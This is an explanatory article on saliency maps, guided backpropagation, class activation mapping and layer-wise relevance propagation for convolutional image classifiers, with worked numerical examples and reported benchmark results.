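# Class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation: tracing a convolutional network's decision back to the image

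## Convolutional networks and the first backward heatmaps, 2013 to 2014

Class activation mapping, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "saxophone". All three work on convolutional neural networks, which remain a cornerstone of computer vision alongside a newer design, the vision transformer, according to the *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. Each method gives a backtracking explanation, meaning that it starts from the network's output for one picture and passes some quantity backward, layer by layer, toward the image. The result is a heatmap, a grid of numbers laid over the picture that show how much each place counted toward the output.

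A heatmap is meant to show which parts of an image led a network to a particular prediction. A network that labels a photograph "dog" may have responded to the dog's face, or to the lawn and tennis ball that often appear with dogs in photographs. Its accuracy on other pictures doesn't show which. Whether a heatmap does depends on the steps between the network's output and the map, most of which are simple enough to work through by hand.

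### From pixels to a class score

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a digital image as a grid of numbers, which in the common 8-bit format run from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image therefore enters the network as 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional layer processes these numbers with filters. A filter is a small block of weights that the network learns in training. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products, and moves on to the next patch. Take a 2 × 2 filter with −1s in the left column and 1s in the right. Over a patch with 10s on the left and 200s on the right, the sum is 380. Over an evenly bright patch it is 0, and over a patch with 200s on the left and 10s on the right it is −380.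 So this filter responds most strongly to vertical edges that are brighter on the right. The grid of sums from one filter is called a feature map, or channel, and a layer with 96 filters produces a stack of 96 channels. Filters in the next layer span the whole stack, so successive layers can combine edges into textures and textures into parts of objects.

After the convolution, the network applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero (ReLU(x) = max(0, x)). The 380 stays and the −380 becomes 0. Many networks then apply max pooling, which shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Each cell of a feature map is called a unit, or neuron, and its value is called its activation.

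Units in later layers depend on more of the image. The region that can affect a unit is called its receptive field. In an example from an earlier edition of the same textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a unit after one 2 × 2 filter depends on four input values, and a unit after two such filters in a row depends on nine.

Most networks of the period had fully connected layers near the output, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the layer below. The last of these layers produces one number, the class score, for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 3 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

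Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on the 2012 ImageNet training set, which contains 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The first layer slides 96 filters of 7 × 7 pixels over a 224 × 224 image and, after pooling, produces 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 cells. After the fifth convolutional layer, there are 256 maps of 6 × 6 cells, and these 9,216 numbers go into the fully connected layers. Each of these cells corresponds to a block of the image about 37 pixels wide, though its receptive field is larger.

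### The gradient as a heatmap

A gradient is a rate of change. If raising one pixel by a tiny amount raises the dog score by 0.02 times that amount, the gradient of the dog score with respect to that pixel is 0.02. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel in a single sweep from output to input, using the chain rule. If the score changes twice as fast as some unit, and that unit changes three times as fast as a pixel, the score changes six times as fast as the pixel along that route. Where several routes connect the pixel to the score, backpropagation adds their products. Training uses the same algorithm to work out how to adjust the weights. When it is used to explain a decision, the weights stay fixed and the sweep continues to the image.

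Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels into a heatmap. If the class score S were a weighted sum of the pixels of an image I, so that S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight in w would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but near a particular image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one, with the gradient of S at that image as the weights. Their heatmap, which they called a saliency map, shows the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels at each pixel.

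They started from the class score rather than the softmax probability, because a probability can rise just from the scores of other classes falling. They gave this reason for the related task of generating a picture typical of a class. In the example above, if the cat score drops from 1 to −1, the probability of "dog" rises from 0.84 to 0.94 while the dog score stays the same.

The map's gradients measure how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, which is different from how much the pixel contributes to the score. If a score is 5 times pixel A plus 1 times pixel B, and A is 0 and B is 10, the gradient is 5 for A and 1 for B, yet the whole score of 10 comes from B. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's own value, called gradient times input, gives 0 for A and 10 for B. Much of the later work on dividing up a score developed from this difference.

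Simonyan and his colleagues used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest. A colour-segmentation program grew each map into an outline of the object, and they drew a box around the outline. They got 46.4% of the test images wrong, counting an image as wrong if all five of their guesses failed. The winner, which had learned from human-drawn boxes, got 29.9% wrong. An error rate of 46.4% was respectable for a network trained only on labels, but the result was partly due to the segmentation program. *Salient deconvolutional networks*, by Mahendran and Vedaldi, reports a later test on 4,276 ImageNet pictures. Outlines grown from gradient maps overlapped the true ones by 57% on average, compared with 46% for outlines grown from the same blur for every picture. Overlap with the object is also weak evidence of what the network used, since a network that relied on the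 lawn around the object ought to have a map that highlights the lawn.

The more visible problem was noise. Gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots, denser over the object than elsewhere. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) hypothesizes that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs and show up in the map. Other researchers had found ways to produce cleaner maps well before then.

### Two other ways back through the ReLU

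Zeiler and Fergus had a different aim from Simonyan's group. They wanted to know what the units inside the network respond to, and for that they built the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, a copy of the network that runs in reverse. The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass. Then it sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one, and works down from there, repeating three operations in each layer:

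- Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum came from. The forward pass has recorded those positions, which Zeiler and Fergus call switches.
- Rectifying sets negative values to zero. Their reasoning was that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a reconstruction of one shouldn't be either.
- Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph. Reconstructions from the nine strongest responses of each feature map showed corners in the second layer, mesh-like textures in the third, dog faces in the fourth and whole keyboards in the fifth. One map in the fifth layer responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the reconstructions showed that it was detecting the grass in the background. They also revealed flaws in the first two layers of an earlier network, and using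 smaller filters that moved in smaller steps improved its accuracy.

Simonyan and his colleagues then showed that backpropagation differs from the deconvnet only at the ReLU. Both methods apply the flipped filter at a convolution and send the signal to the position of the maximum at max pooling. At the ReLU, backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the unit's input was negative in the forward pass. The deconvnet instead blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward pass.

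Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two. They had built a network without max pooling, so there were no switches to record, and for its higher layers the deconvnet no longer gave recognizable images. Their remedy, guided backpropagation, blocks the signal if either number is negative. Write *a* for the value that entered the ReLU in the forward pass and *R* for the signal arriving from above. In the form that *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives them, the rules are then:

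- gradient: pass *R* if *a* > 0, otherwise pass 0
- deconvnet: pass max(0, *R*)
- guided backpropagation: pass max(0, *R*) if *a* > 0, otherwise pass 0

Three units are enough to see all the differences.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the ReLU, forward | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Signal arriving from above | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient passes down | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvnet passes down | 0 | 4 | 5 |
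| Guided backpropagation passes down | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Unit 1 was active and counted against the output. The gradient keeps that negative evidence, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation discard it. Unit 2 was off in the forward pass, so a slight change to it could not have affected the output, but the deconvnet still passes a 4 back through it. Neither method computes a true gradient, as Springenberg and his colleagues acknowledge.

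Repeated over many layers, the guided rule is very selective. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel shows up only if some path leads from it to the output along which every unit was active and every derivative is positive. Most pixels have no such path and stay at zero, which is why the backgrounds are empty. Springenberg's group meant the method to show the part of an image that most strongly activates a given unit. They supported it with side-by-side comparisons in which its pictures were crisper than those from the gradient or the deconvnet, with or without pooling. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues made a similar comparison and took the increasing sharpness as progress.

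### Why the sharp pictures hardly change with the class

Heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" made from the same photograph should differ. This property, called class sensitivity, is part of what researchers mean by faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the network used rather than just what looks right to a person.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared gradient, deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps on VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they chose two classes at random, made a map for each, and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was far larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat.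 This changed the gradient map considerably but left the other two almost the same.

Their explanation is that the two sharper methods largely redraw the input. The argument is easiest to follow in a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, all with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so an accurate map of what determines its class score should look like noise. In the backward pass, the contribution to the map at a single image patch *y* is a sum over all filters *w*, each multiplied by the weight *V* that connects its unit to the class score.

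Guided backpropagation includes a filter in this sum only if its unit was active, meaning that *w*·*y* was positive. Random filters point in all directions, but those with active units all have a positive component along *y*, and their components perpendicular to *y* cancel on average. Their average is therefore a scaled copy of the patch, √(2/π)·*c*·*y*/‖*y*‖, where *c* is the spread of the random weights. The backward ReLU also removes every negative *V*, so no negative terms remain to cancel these copies. Together, the patches reconstruct the photograph. The class affects the result only through *V*, and the positive values of *V* have the same average for every class.

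With the plain gradient, *V* keeps both signs, so the copies cancel and leave noise, as they should. The deconvnet also gives noise in this small network, because it doesn't check which units are active. Max pooling supplies that check, because its switches mostly select active units. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a photograph of a tabby cat, using 256 random filters. Only guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat until they added pooling, after which the deconvnet did too.

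In a trained network the filters are no longer random, so the proof holds only as a looser approximation. Training makes the filters favour certain patches, mainly edges, and the rest of the image drops out, leaving the clean outline on an empty background that people found so convincing. This selection happens in the convolutional layers, which all classes share. That fits the finding that guided maps look much the same after random numbers replace the trained weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts this finding among the strongest evidence against the method.

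Even the plain gradient may depend little on which class is chosen. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the switches and the record of active units from one forward pass, then started the backward pass from the most active unit, another unit at random, or a random mixture of all of them. In the deeper layers the pictures barely differed, including those made with the gradient. They concluded that the gradient and their own version of guided backpropagation highlight whatever object the forward pass has picked up, almost regardless of the class chosen. The deconvnet singled out the object even less, with a response spread almost evenly over the picture. Nie and colleagues call the gradient class-sensitive, but the two results may be compatible. A grainy map can change at nearly every pixel, producing a large measured distance, while the bright region stays over the same object. The panda example doesn't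 settle whether the gradient is class-sensitive, because altering the photograph also changed which units were active.

Both groups agree on the backward ReLU. It is the main source of the sharpness, and no one derived it from what the network computes. The sharpness also didn't help in Mahendran and Vedaldi's segmentation test. Guided-style maps did slightly worse than gradient maps with the same network, and deconvnet maps hardly beat the fixed blur.

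### Testing a step

Zeiler and Fergus had also tried a method that needs no backward pass, sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball was still visible the network predicted "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel affected the classification most. An accurate picture of what activates one feature map can therefore be misleading as an explanation of the label.

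A reader can check any step between output and heatmap in three ways. An arithmetic check tests whether the numbers add up as the method requires. For example, if a rule is supposed to divide a score of 10 among four units, their shares must sum to 10. An assumption check tests whether the condition behind the step holds for this network and this image. The gradient, for example, describes only changes too small to switch a ReLU on or off, so for a unit whose input is −1, it doesn't show what happens when that input rises by 2. An intervention check involves changing the part that the step marks as important and observing the output, as in the grey square test.

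## Global average pooling and class activation mapping, 2013 to 2015

The networks studied by Zeiler and Fergus and by Simonyan's group have fully connected layers that mix all the cells of the last feature maps and apply ReLUs, so there is no simple way to divide a class score among places in the image. Class activation mapping (CAM) works on networks that have only an average and a weighted sum between the last feature maps and the class scores.

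### Averages in place of fully connected layers

*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) introduced the average for a different reason, to replace fully connected layers. Those layers are prone to overfitting, which means they fit the training pictures closely and do worse on new ones. They also make it hard to follow how information about the classes gets back to the convolutional layers during training. In the paper's network, the last convolutional layer produces one feature map per class, and the mean of each map goes straight into the softmax as that class's score. This operation, global average pooling, has no weights to learn.

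"Network In Network" tested global average pooling on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. With a fully connected layer at the end, the network got 11.59% of the test pictures wrong. Adding dropout, which switches off random activations during training, reduced the error to 10.88%. Replacing the fully connected layer with global average pooling reduced it to 10.41%. In a more conventional network, pooling gave a lower error (16.46%) than the plain fully connected layer (17.56%), but a higher one than the fully connected layer with dropout (15.99%).

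Lin and colleagues also looked at the ten final maps for some test pictures. The strongest activations in the true class's map lay roughly over the object, even though the network had learned from labels alone. They suggested that such maps might help detect objects, but didn't test this.

### Splitting the score over the grid

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) showed that a network doesn't need one map per class for this. The paper's networks average each of 1,024 feature maps and compute every class score as a weighted sum of the averages. For a given class c, fₖ(x, y) is the activation of feature map k at cell (x, y), wₖ is the weight of map k in the score of class c, and N is the number of cells in the grid.

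1. The average of map k is Fₖ = (1/N) Σ fₖ(x, y), summed over all cells.
2. The class score is S_c = Σ wₖFₖ, summed over all maps.
3. Putting the first line into the second gives a sum over maps of sums over cells. The order of addition makes no difference, so S_c is also (1/N) times a sum over cells of sums over maps.
4. The inner sum, M_c(x, y) = Σ wₖfₖ(x, y), is one number per cell. These numbers form the class activation map, and their mean is the class score.

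Zhou and colleagues write Fₖ as a sum instead of a mean, so their map adds up to the score. The two versions differ only by the constant factor N. Zhou and colleagues also set the bias to zero. A fully connected layer normally adds this constant to each score, and that part of the score would not belong to any cell.

For example, a network might have two feature maps of four cells each, with weights of 2 and −1 for class A and −1 and 1 for class B.

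| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Class A: 2 × map 1 − map 2 | 8 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Class B: map 2 − map 1 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The network uses the two averages to compute scores of 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 for class A and −1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0 for class B. These scores match the means of the two class maps, so CAM passes the arithmetic check. It also passes an intervention check if the intervention is on the last layer. Setting the 4 in feature map 1 to zero lowers the score of class A from 1 to −1. This drop of 2 equals the 8 in class A's map divided by four cells.

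For the same image, CAM's maps for two classes differ only because the class weights differ, so the method is directly sensitive to class. When Zhou and colleagues' network was given a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

The split is exact for the class score, but less so for the probability. For example, adding 1 to both classes' weights for feature map 1 raises both scores by 1 and leaves the softmax probabilities at 0.73 and 0.27, but it changes the top-left cell of class B's map from −4 to 0. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every picture can therefore have different class activation maps.

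Turning the map into colours loses more information. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two usual methods. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum. Class B's bottom cells then become 1, as bright as class A's top-left cell, although class B has a score of 0. The other stretches the values to run from 0 to 1. Class B's top-right cell, which contributed nothing, then gets a brightness of 0.67. Colours are therefore a poor guide to the amount of evidence, and comparing them between classes or pictures can mislead.

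### Rebuilding the networks

CAM requires a network to end with global average pooling and a single fully connected layer, so Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet. They replaced the top layers with a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters followed by this ending, then retrained the networks on ImageNet. They removed enough layers to leave a fairly fine grid, with 13 × 13 cells for AlexNet and 14 × 14 for the other two. The resulting heatmaps explain the rebuilt networks, not the originals. Grad-CAM, a generalization from 2016, removed the need to rebuild.

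Zhou and colleagues reported that classification accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases. That figure fits the top-5 error, which counts a picture as wrong only if the true label is missing from the network's five best guesses. The top-1 error, which considers only the best guess, rose by more.

| Error on the ImageNet validation set | Top-1, original | Top-1, rebuilt | Top-5, original | Top-5, rebuilt |
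|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet, with two more convolutional layers added | 42.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

### Drawing boxes from the maps

To locate an object, Zhou and colleagues kept the part of the map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They did this for each of the network's five top predictions. In the ImageNet contest (ILSVRC), a prediction counts as correct if the label is right and the box overlaps the true one enough, which usually means that the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together.

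On the validation set, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 localization error of 43.0%, compared with 50.6% for gradient maps from the original GoogLeNet. The 43.0% includes the 13.2% of images for which the true label was missing from the five guesses, an error unrelated to the maps. When the label was among the guesses, the box was correct about two-thirds of the time.

The best-known result is a 37.1% error on the test set, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on human-drawn boxes. The plain 20% rule gave an error of 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 37.1% by submitting a tight and a loose box for each of the top two predictions and one loose box for the third. The gradient maps of Simonyan's group had an error of 46.4%, so more than half of the improvement over them came from choosing boxes differently. AlexNet was also a weak baseline by then, since a GoogLeNet trained on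 boxes had an error of 26.7%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried max pooling over each whole map in place of the average. They expected averaging to cover more of the object, because every part the network finds raises the average, while the maximum changes only if the new part is the strongest. Average pooling did localize better, with a validation error of 43.0% compared with 45.3% for max pooling. Part of this gap comes from classification, where max pooling's error was 0.7 points higher.

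In another test, on photographs of 200 bird species, the box was right for 41.0% of the pictures, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes and retraining the final classifier raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% using human-drawn boxes. The highlighted regions evidently contained many of the features that distinguish one species from another.

### From a grid cell to a patch of the image

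The derivation produces a grid of perhaps 14 × 14 numbers, which Zhou and colleagues enlarged to the size of the photograph to make a heatmap. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell then covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The heatmap is correct only if each cell's value comes mainly from the block it covers, and the derivation does not guarantee this.

The receptive field of a cell is far larger than the block. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula for the field's width. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all earlier layers, and one is added to the total. In the rebuilt VGGnet, the convolutional layers add 4, 8, 24, 48 and 128 pixels from the first block to the last, and the four pooling layers add 1, 2, 4 and 8. With the final one, the width is 228 pixels, so a cell near the middle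 can depend on almost the whole image. For ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, the paper lists a width of 483 pixels, with cells 32 pixels apart.

These widths overstate the problem, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have much more influence than those at the edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence tends towards a bell curve that fills only a fraction of the field. In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) measured this curve for VGG-16 by averaging gradients over many images. They found a standard deviation of 32 to 33 pixels, which is still wide compared with the 16-pixel block beneath a cell. If influence follows this curve, only about 4% of it comes from that block, and a little under half comes from a square about 65 pixels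 wide. An enlarged map can therefore show the right general area on average, but its finer outlines mean little.

One argument for enlarging the map is that convolution treats all places alike, so if an object moves 16 pixels to the right, its activations move one cell to the right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives this as the reason the assumption holds reasonably well in practice, though it calls the enlargement "not theoretically justified". But the argument shows only that a cell and its evidence move together, which would also be true of a filter that responded to something 50 pixels to its left. Training doesn't rule out such filters, because it constrains only the total and not where its parts arise. The textbook also describes a clear failure in DeepLab, a network whose filters skip pixels at regular intervals. DeepLab's class activation maps have a checkerboard pattern even when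 the object is in one place.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested the assumption that a cell depends on the area of the image beneath it. They altered an image's pixels step by step to push one cell's activations towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended mainly on the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In face-recognition networks, the top row of cells depended on the area beneath it in a 34-layer network, but on the middle of the face in networks with 50 and 101 layers. They conclude that CAM-based methods are unreliable for deep networks. Their evidence is a few example images, which show that the assumption can fail but not how often.

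Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network in which the assumption has to hold. They replaced many of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters, so that each cell depends only on a small patch of the image. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the network's top five guesses included the true label for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. The network computes a class score with the same averages and weighted sums as CAM, but each cell's share of the score can be traced to a known patch of the image.

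### What a box score measures

Overlap with the object is no better evidence of faithfulness for CAM than for gradient maps. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often recognized the tench, a fish, by the fingers of the person holding it, so a box drawn around an accurate heatmap would fall on the fingers and count as an error.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, make a similar point about ducks. Water can be a stronger sign of a duck than the duck's feet. A map that correctly ranks regions by how strongly they indicate "duck" will then rank the water above the feet, so no threshold can separate the bird from the background.

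Choe and colleagues also tested a map made without any network, a round blob in the centre of every picture. It gave a correct box for 52.5% of their ImageNet test pictures, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. CAM averaged 63.5% over three networks, only 11 points more than the blob. Both figures assume that the true class is known and that each method uses its best threshold. Five later methods, all designed to cover more of the object, scored between 1.4 points below CAM and 0.3 points above it. Choe and colleagues attribute much of the progress reported in earlier papers to differences in how researchers chose thresholds and other settings. Papers still use the ImageNet test, among them *Region-CAM* (2025), which also finds that the threshold affects the results.

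*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends using CAM for a quick look at which tissue a model responds to, then confirming the result with Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation or a pathologist's annotations. Grad-CAM can't provide independent confirmation if it uses the same last layer as CAM. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* shows that on a network ending in global average pooling, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. A pathologist's annotations, like bounding boxes, show only where the relevant tissue is.

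## Layer-wise relevance propagation: dividing the score among the pixels, 2015

Class activation mapping splits a class score exactly, but only among the cells of the last feature maps, and only in networks that end with an average and a weighted sum. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to carry the whole score back to the pixels, in networks that others had already trained. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the class score among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on down to the image. Each neuron's or pixel's share is its relevance. Positive relevance represents evidence for the class, and negative relevance represents evidence against it.

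### Conservation and the basic rule

The central requirement is conservation, which means that the relevances in each layer must add up to the class score. Bach and colleagues impose this at each neuron, which must pass all the relevance it receives from above to its inputs, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

A propagation rule determines how much each input gets. The simplest rule, now called LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed in the forward pass. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and a connection of weight wⱼₖ to neuron k, it contributes aⱼwⱼₖ to that neuron. Write zₖ for the sum of all contributions to neuron k plus its bias, before the ReLU. The relevance of neuron j is then

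Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ

where the sum runs over all the neurons that j feeds. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two inputs that contributed 4 and 2. They receive 4 and 2. If they had contributed 4 and −1, for a total of 3, they would receive 8 and −2.

In the networks that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt, LRP-0 reproduces the class activation map at the last convolutional layer. A cell's total relevance over all feature maps is its value in that map divided by the number of cells. In the earlier example with two feature maps, class A's score of 1 is split across the four cells as 2, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. CAM then enlarges this grid, while LRP continues back through the convolutions.

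Conservation alone doesn't determine how to divide the score. In an example from Bach and colleagues, a linear classifier's score of 2 is the sum of two contributions, 3 and −1. One method assigns the inputs 3 and −1. Another divides the score in proportion to the contributions' absolute values, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2. Bach and colleagues rejected the second method as unrealistic for many problems, because every share then has the same sign as the score and no input can count against the prediction. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and left the choice of rule to the user or to later research.

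### A worked example

A network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and two hidden neurons is enough to show how much the choice matters.

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1
- output = h₁ − h₂ = 2

LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 2 at the output. The hidden neurons contributed 3 and −1, so h₁ receives 3 and h₂ receives −1. The inputs contributed 1 and 2 to h₁, so x₁ receives 1 from it and x₂ receives 2. They contributed 2 and −1 to h₂, whose relevance is −1, so x₁ receives −2 from it and x₂ receives 1. The totals are −1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

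The z-plus rule counts only positive contributions. Only h₁ contributed positively to the output, so it receives the full relevance of 2 and h₂ receives none. The rule then splits this relevance between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 2, so x₁ receives 2/3 and x₂ receives 4/3.

Both results add up to 2, as conservation requires, so we can't use conservation to choose between the two rules. They disagree about x₁, which is evidence against the output under LRP-0 and evidence for it under the z-plus rule.

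Changing the input doesn't settle the matter either. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.5 raises the output from 2 to 2.5, because h₂ falls to zero faster than h₁ shrinks. This increase agrees with the negative sign. Lowering x₁ from 0.5 to 0 brings the output back down to 2, because h₂ is already zero and only h₁ changes. Removing x₁ altogether therefore has zero net effect on the output, which matches neither −1 nor 2/3.

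### Why LRP-0 is gradient times input

The gradient of the output with respect to x₁ is −1, made up of 1 through h₁ and −2 through h₂. With respect to x₂ it is 1.5, made up of 1 and 0.5. Multiplying these gradients by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives −1 and 3, exactly the result of LRP-0. The same happens in every ReLU network, and the proof takes three steps:

1. At the output, the relevance is the score itself. The gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1, so relevance equals activation times gradient there.
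2. Suppose this holds in some layer, so that Rₖ = aₖgₖ, where gₖ is the gradient of the score with respect to aₖ. If neuron k is active, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged and aₖ = zₖ. The division by zₖ in the rule cancels aₖ, and neuron j receives aⱼwⱼₖgₖ from neuron k. If neuron k is inactive, its relevance is 0 and it passes nothing down, just as in backpropagation.
3. Adding up over all k gives aⱼ times the sum of wⱼₖgₖ over the active neurons. By the chain rule that sum is the gradient with respect to aⱼ, so relevance equals activation times gradient in the layer below as well, and so on down to the pixels.

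The argument still holds with biases, as long as zₖ includes them and their share of the relevance is not redistributed to the inputs. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) credit the result to a 2016 paper by Kindermans and others.

This weakens one part of the case that Bach and colleagues made in 2015. They argued that gradients at the input cannot explain a score, because the gradient of a function at a point has no direct relationship to its value there. That is true of functions in general, but in a ReLU network without biases, the products of gradient and input add up exactly to the score. The criticism does apply to the bare gradient, which Simonyan's group had used. However, LRP-0 has no advantage over gradient times input, so any improvement has to come from the other LRP rules.

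The equality also depends on the ReLU. Bach and colleagues trained some of their networks with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which flattens out for large inputs. For an input of 3, tanh returns 0.995 and its slope is only 0.01, so backpropagation almost blocks the signal. LRP-0 instead uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.33, so it can credit a neuron that is strongly active but barely responds to small changes in its input.

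### The other rules

When a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, LRP-0 divides by a number close to zero. For example, if the contributions are 10 and −9.9 and the neuron's relevance is 1, the inputs receive 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies, the epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) added the gamma rule.

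In the table, a superscript plus replaces negative values with zero, and a superscript minus replaces positive values with zero. The sums run over all inputs to neuron k, including the bias.

| Rule | Share of neuron k's relevance that goes to input j | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ | Divide by contribution |
| Epsilon | aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε), or zₖ − ε if zₖ is negative | Damp neurons whose inputs nearly cancel |
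| Gamma | aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) | Favour positive contributions |
| Alpha-beta | α(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σ(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ − β(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σ(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻, with α − β = 1 | Set the weight of positive and negative contributions separately |
| Z-plus | (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σ(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ | Use positive contributions only |

The z-plus rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The gamma rule matches LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows. Bach and colleagues wrote the alpha-beta rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, so β = −1 in their paper corresponds to β = 1 in the later notation.

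The epsilon rule does not conserve relevance exactly. With ε = 1, the neuron whose inputs contributed 10 and −9.9 passes on 9.1 and −9, so only about 0.1 of its relevance of 1 reaches the layer below. The ε term absorbs the rest, and when ε is very large it absorbs nearly all of the relevance.

Applied to the worked example, the rules give these results:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
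| LRP-0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 in both layers | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 in both layers | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = 1 in both layers | −2.67 | 4.67 | 2 |
| Z-plus in both layers | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| LRP-0 at the output, z-plus below | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the gamma rule, the sign of x₁'s relevance depends on γ, which the user chooses. The relevance is negative when γ is below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and positive above it, while the total relevance stays at 2.

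The alpha-beta row adjusts the formula for h₁. Both inputs contribute positively to h₁, so the β part has nothing to divide. With α = 2, the unadjusted formula would double the relevance of h₁, and the inputs' relevance would add up to 6. The table instead distributes h₁'s relevance to its positive inputs just once. Checking the totals in real software would catch this kind of doubling.

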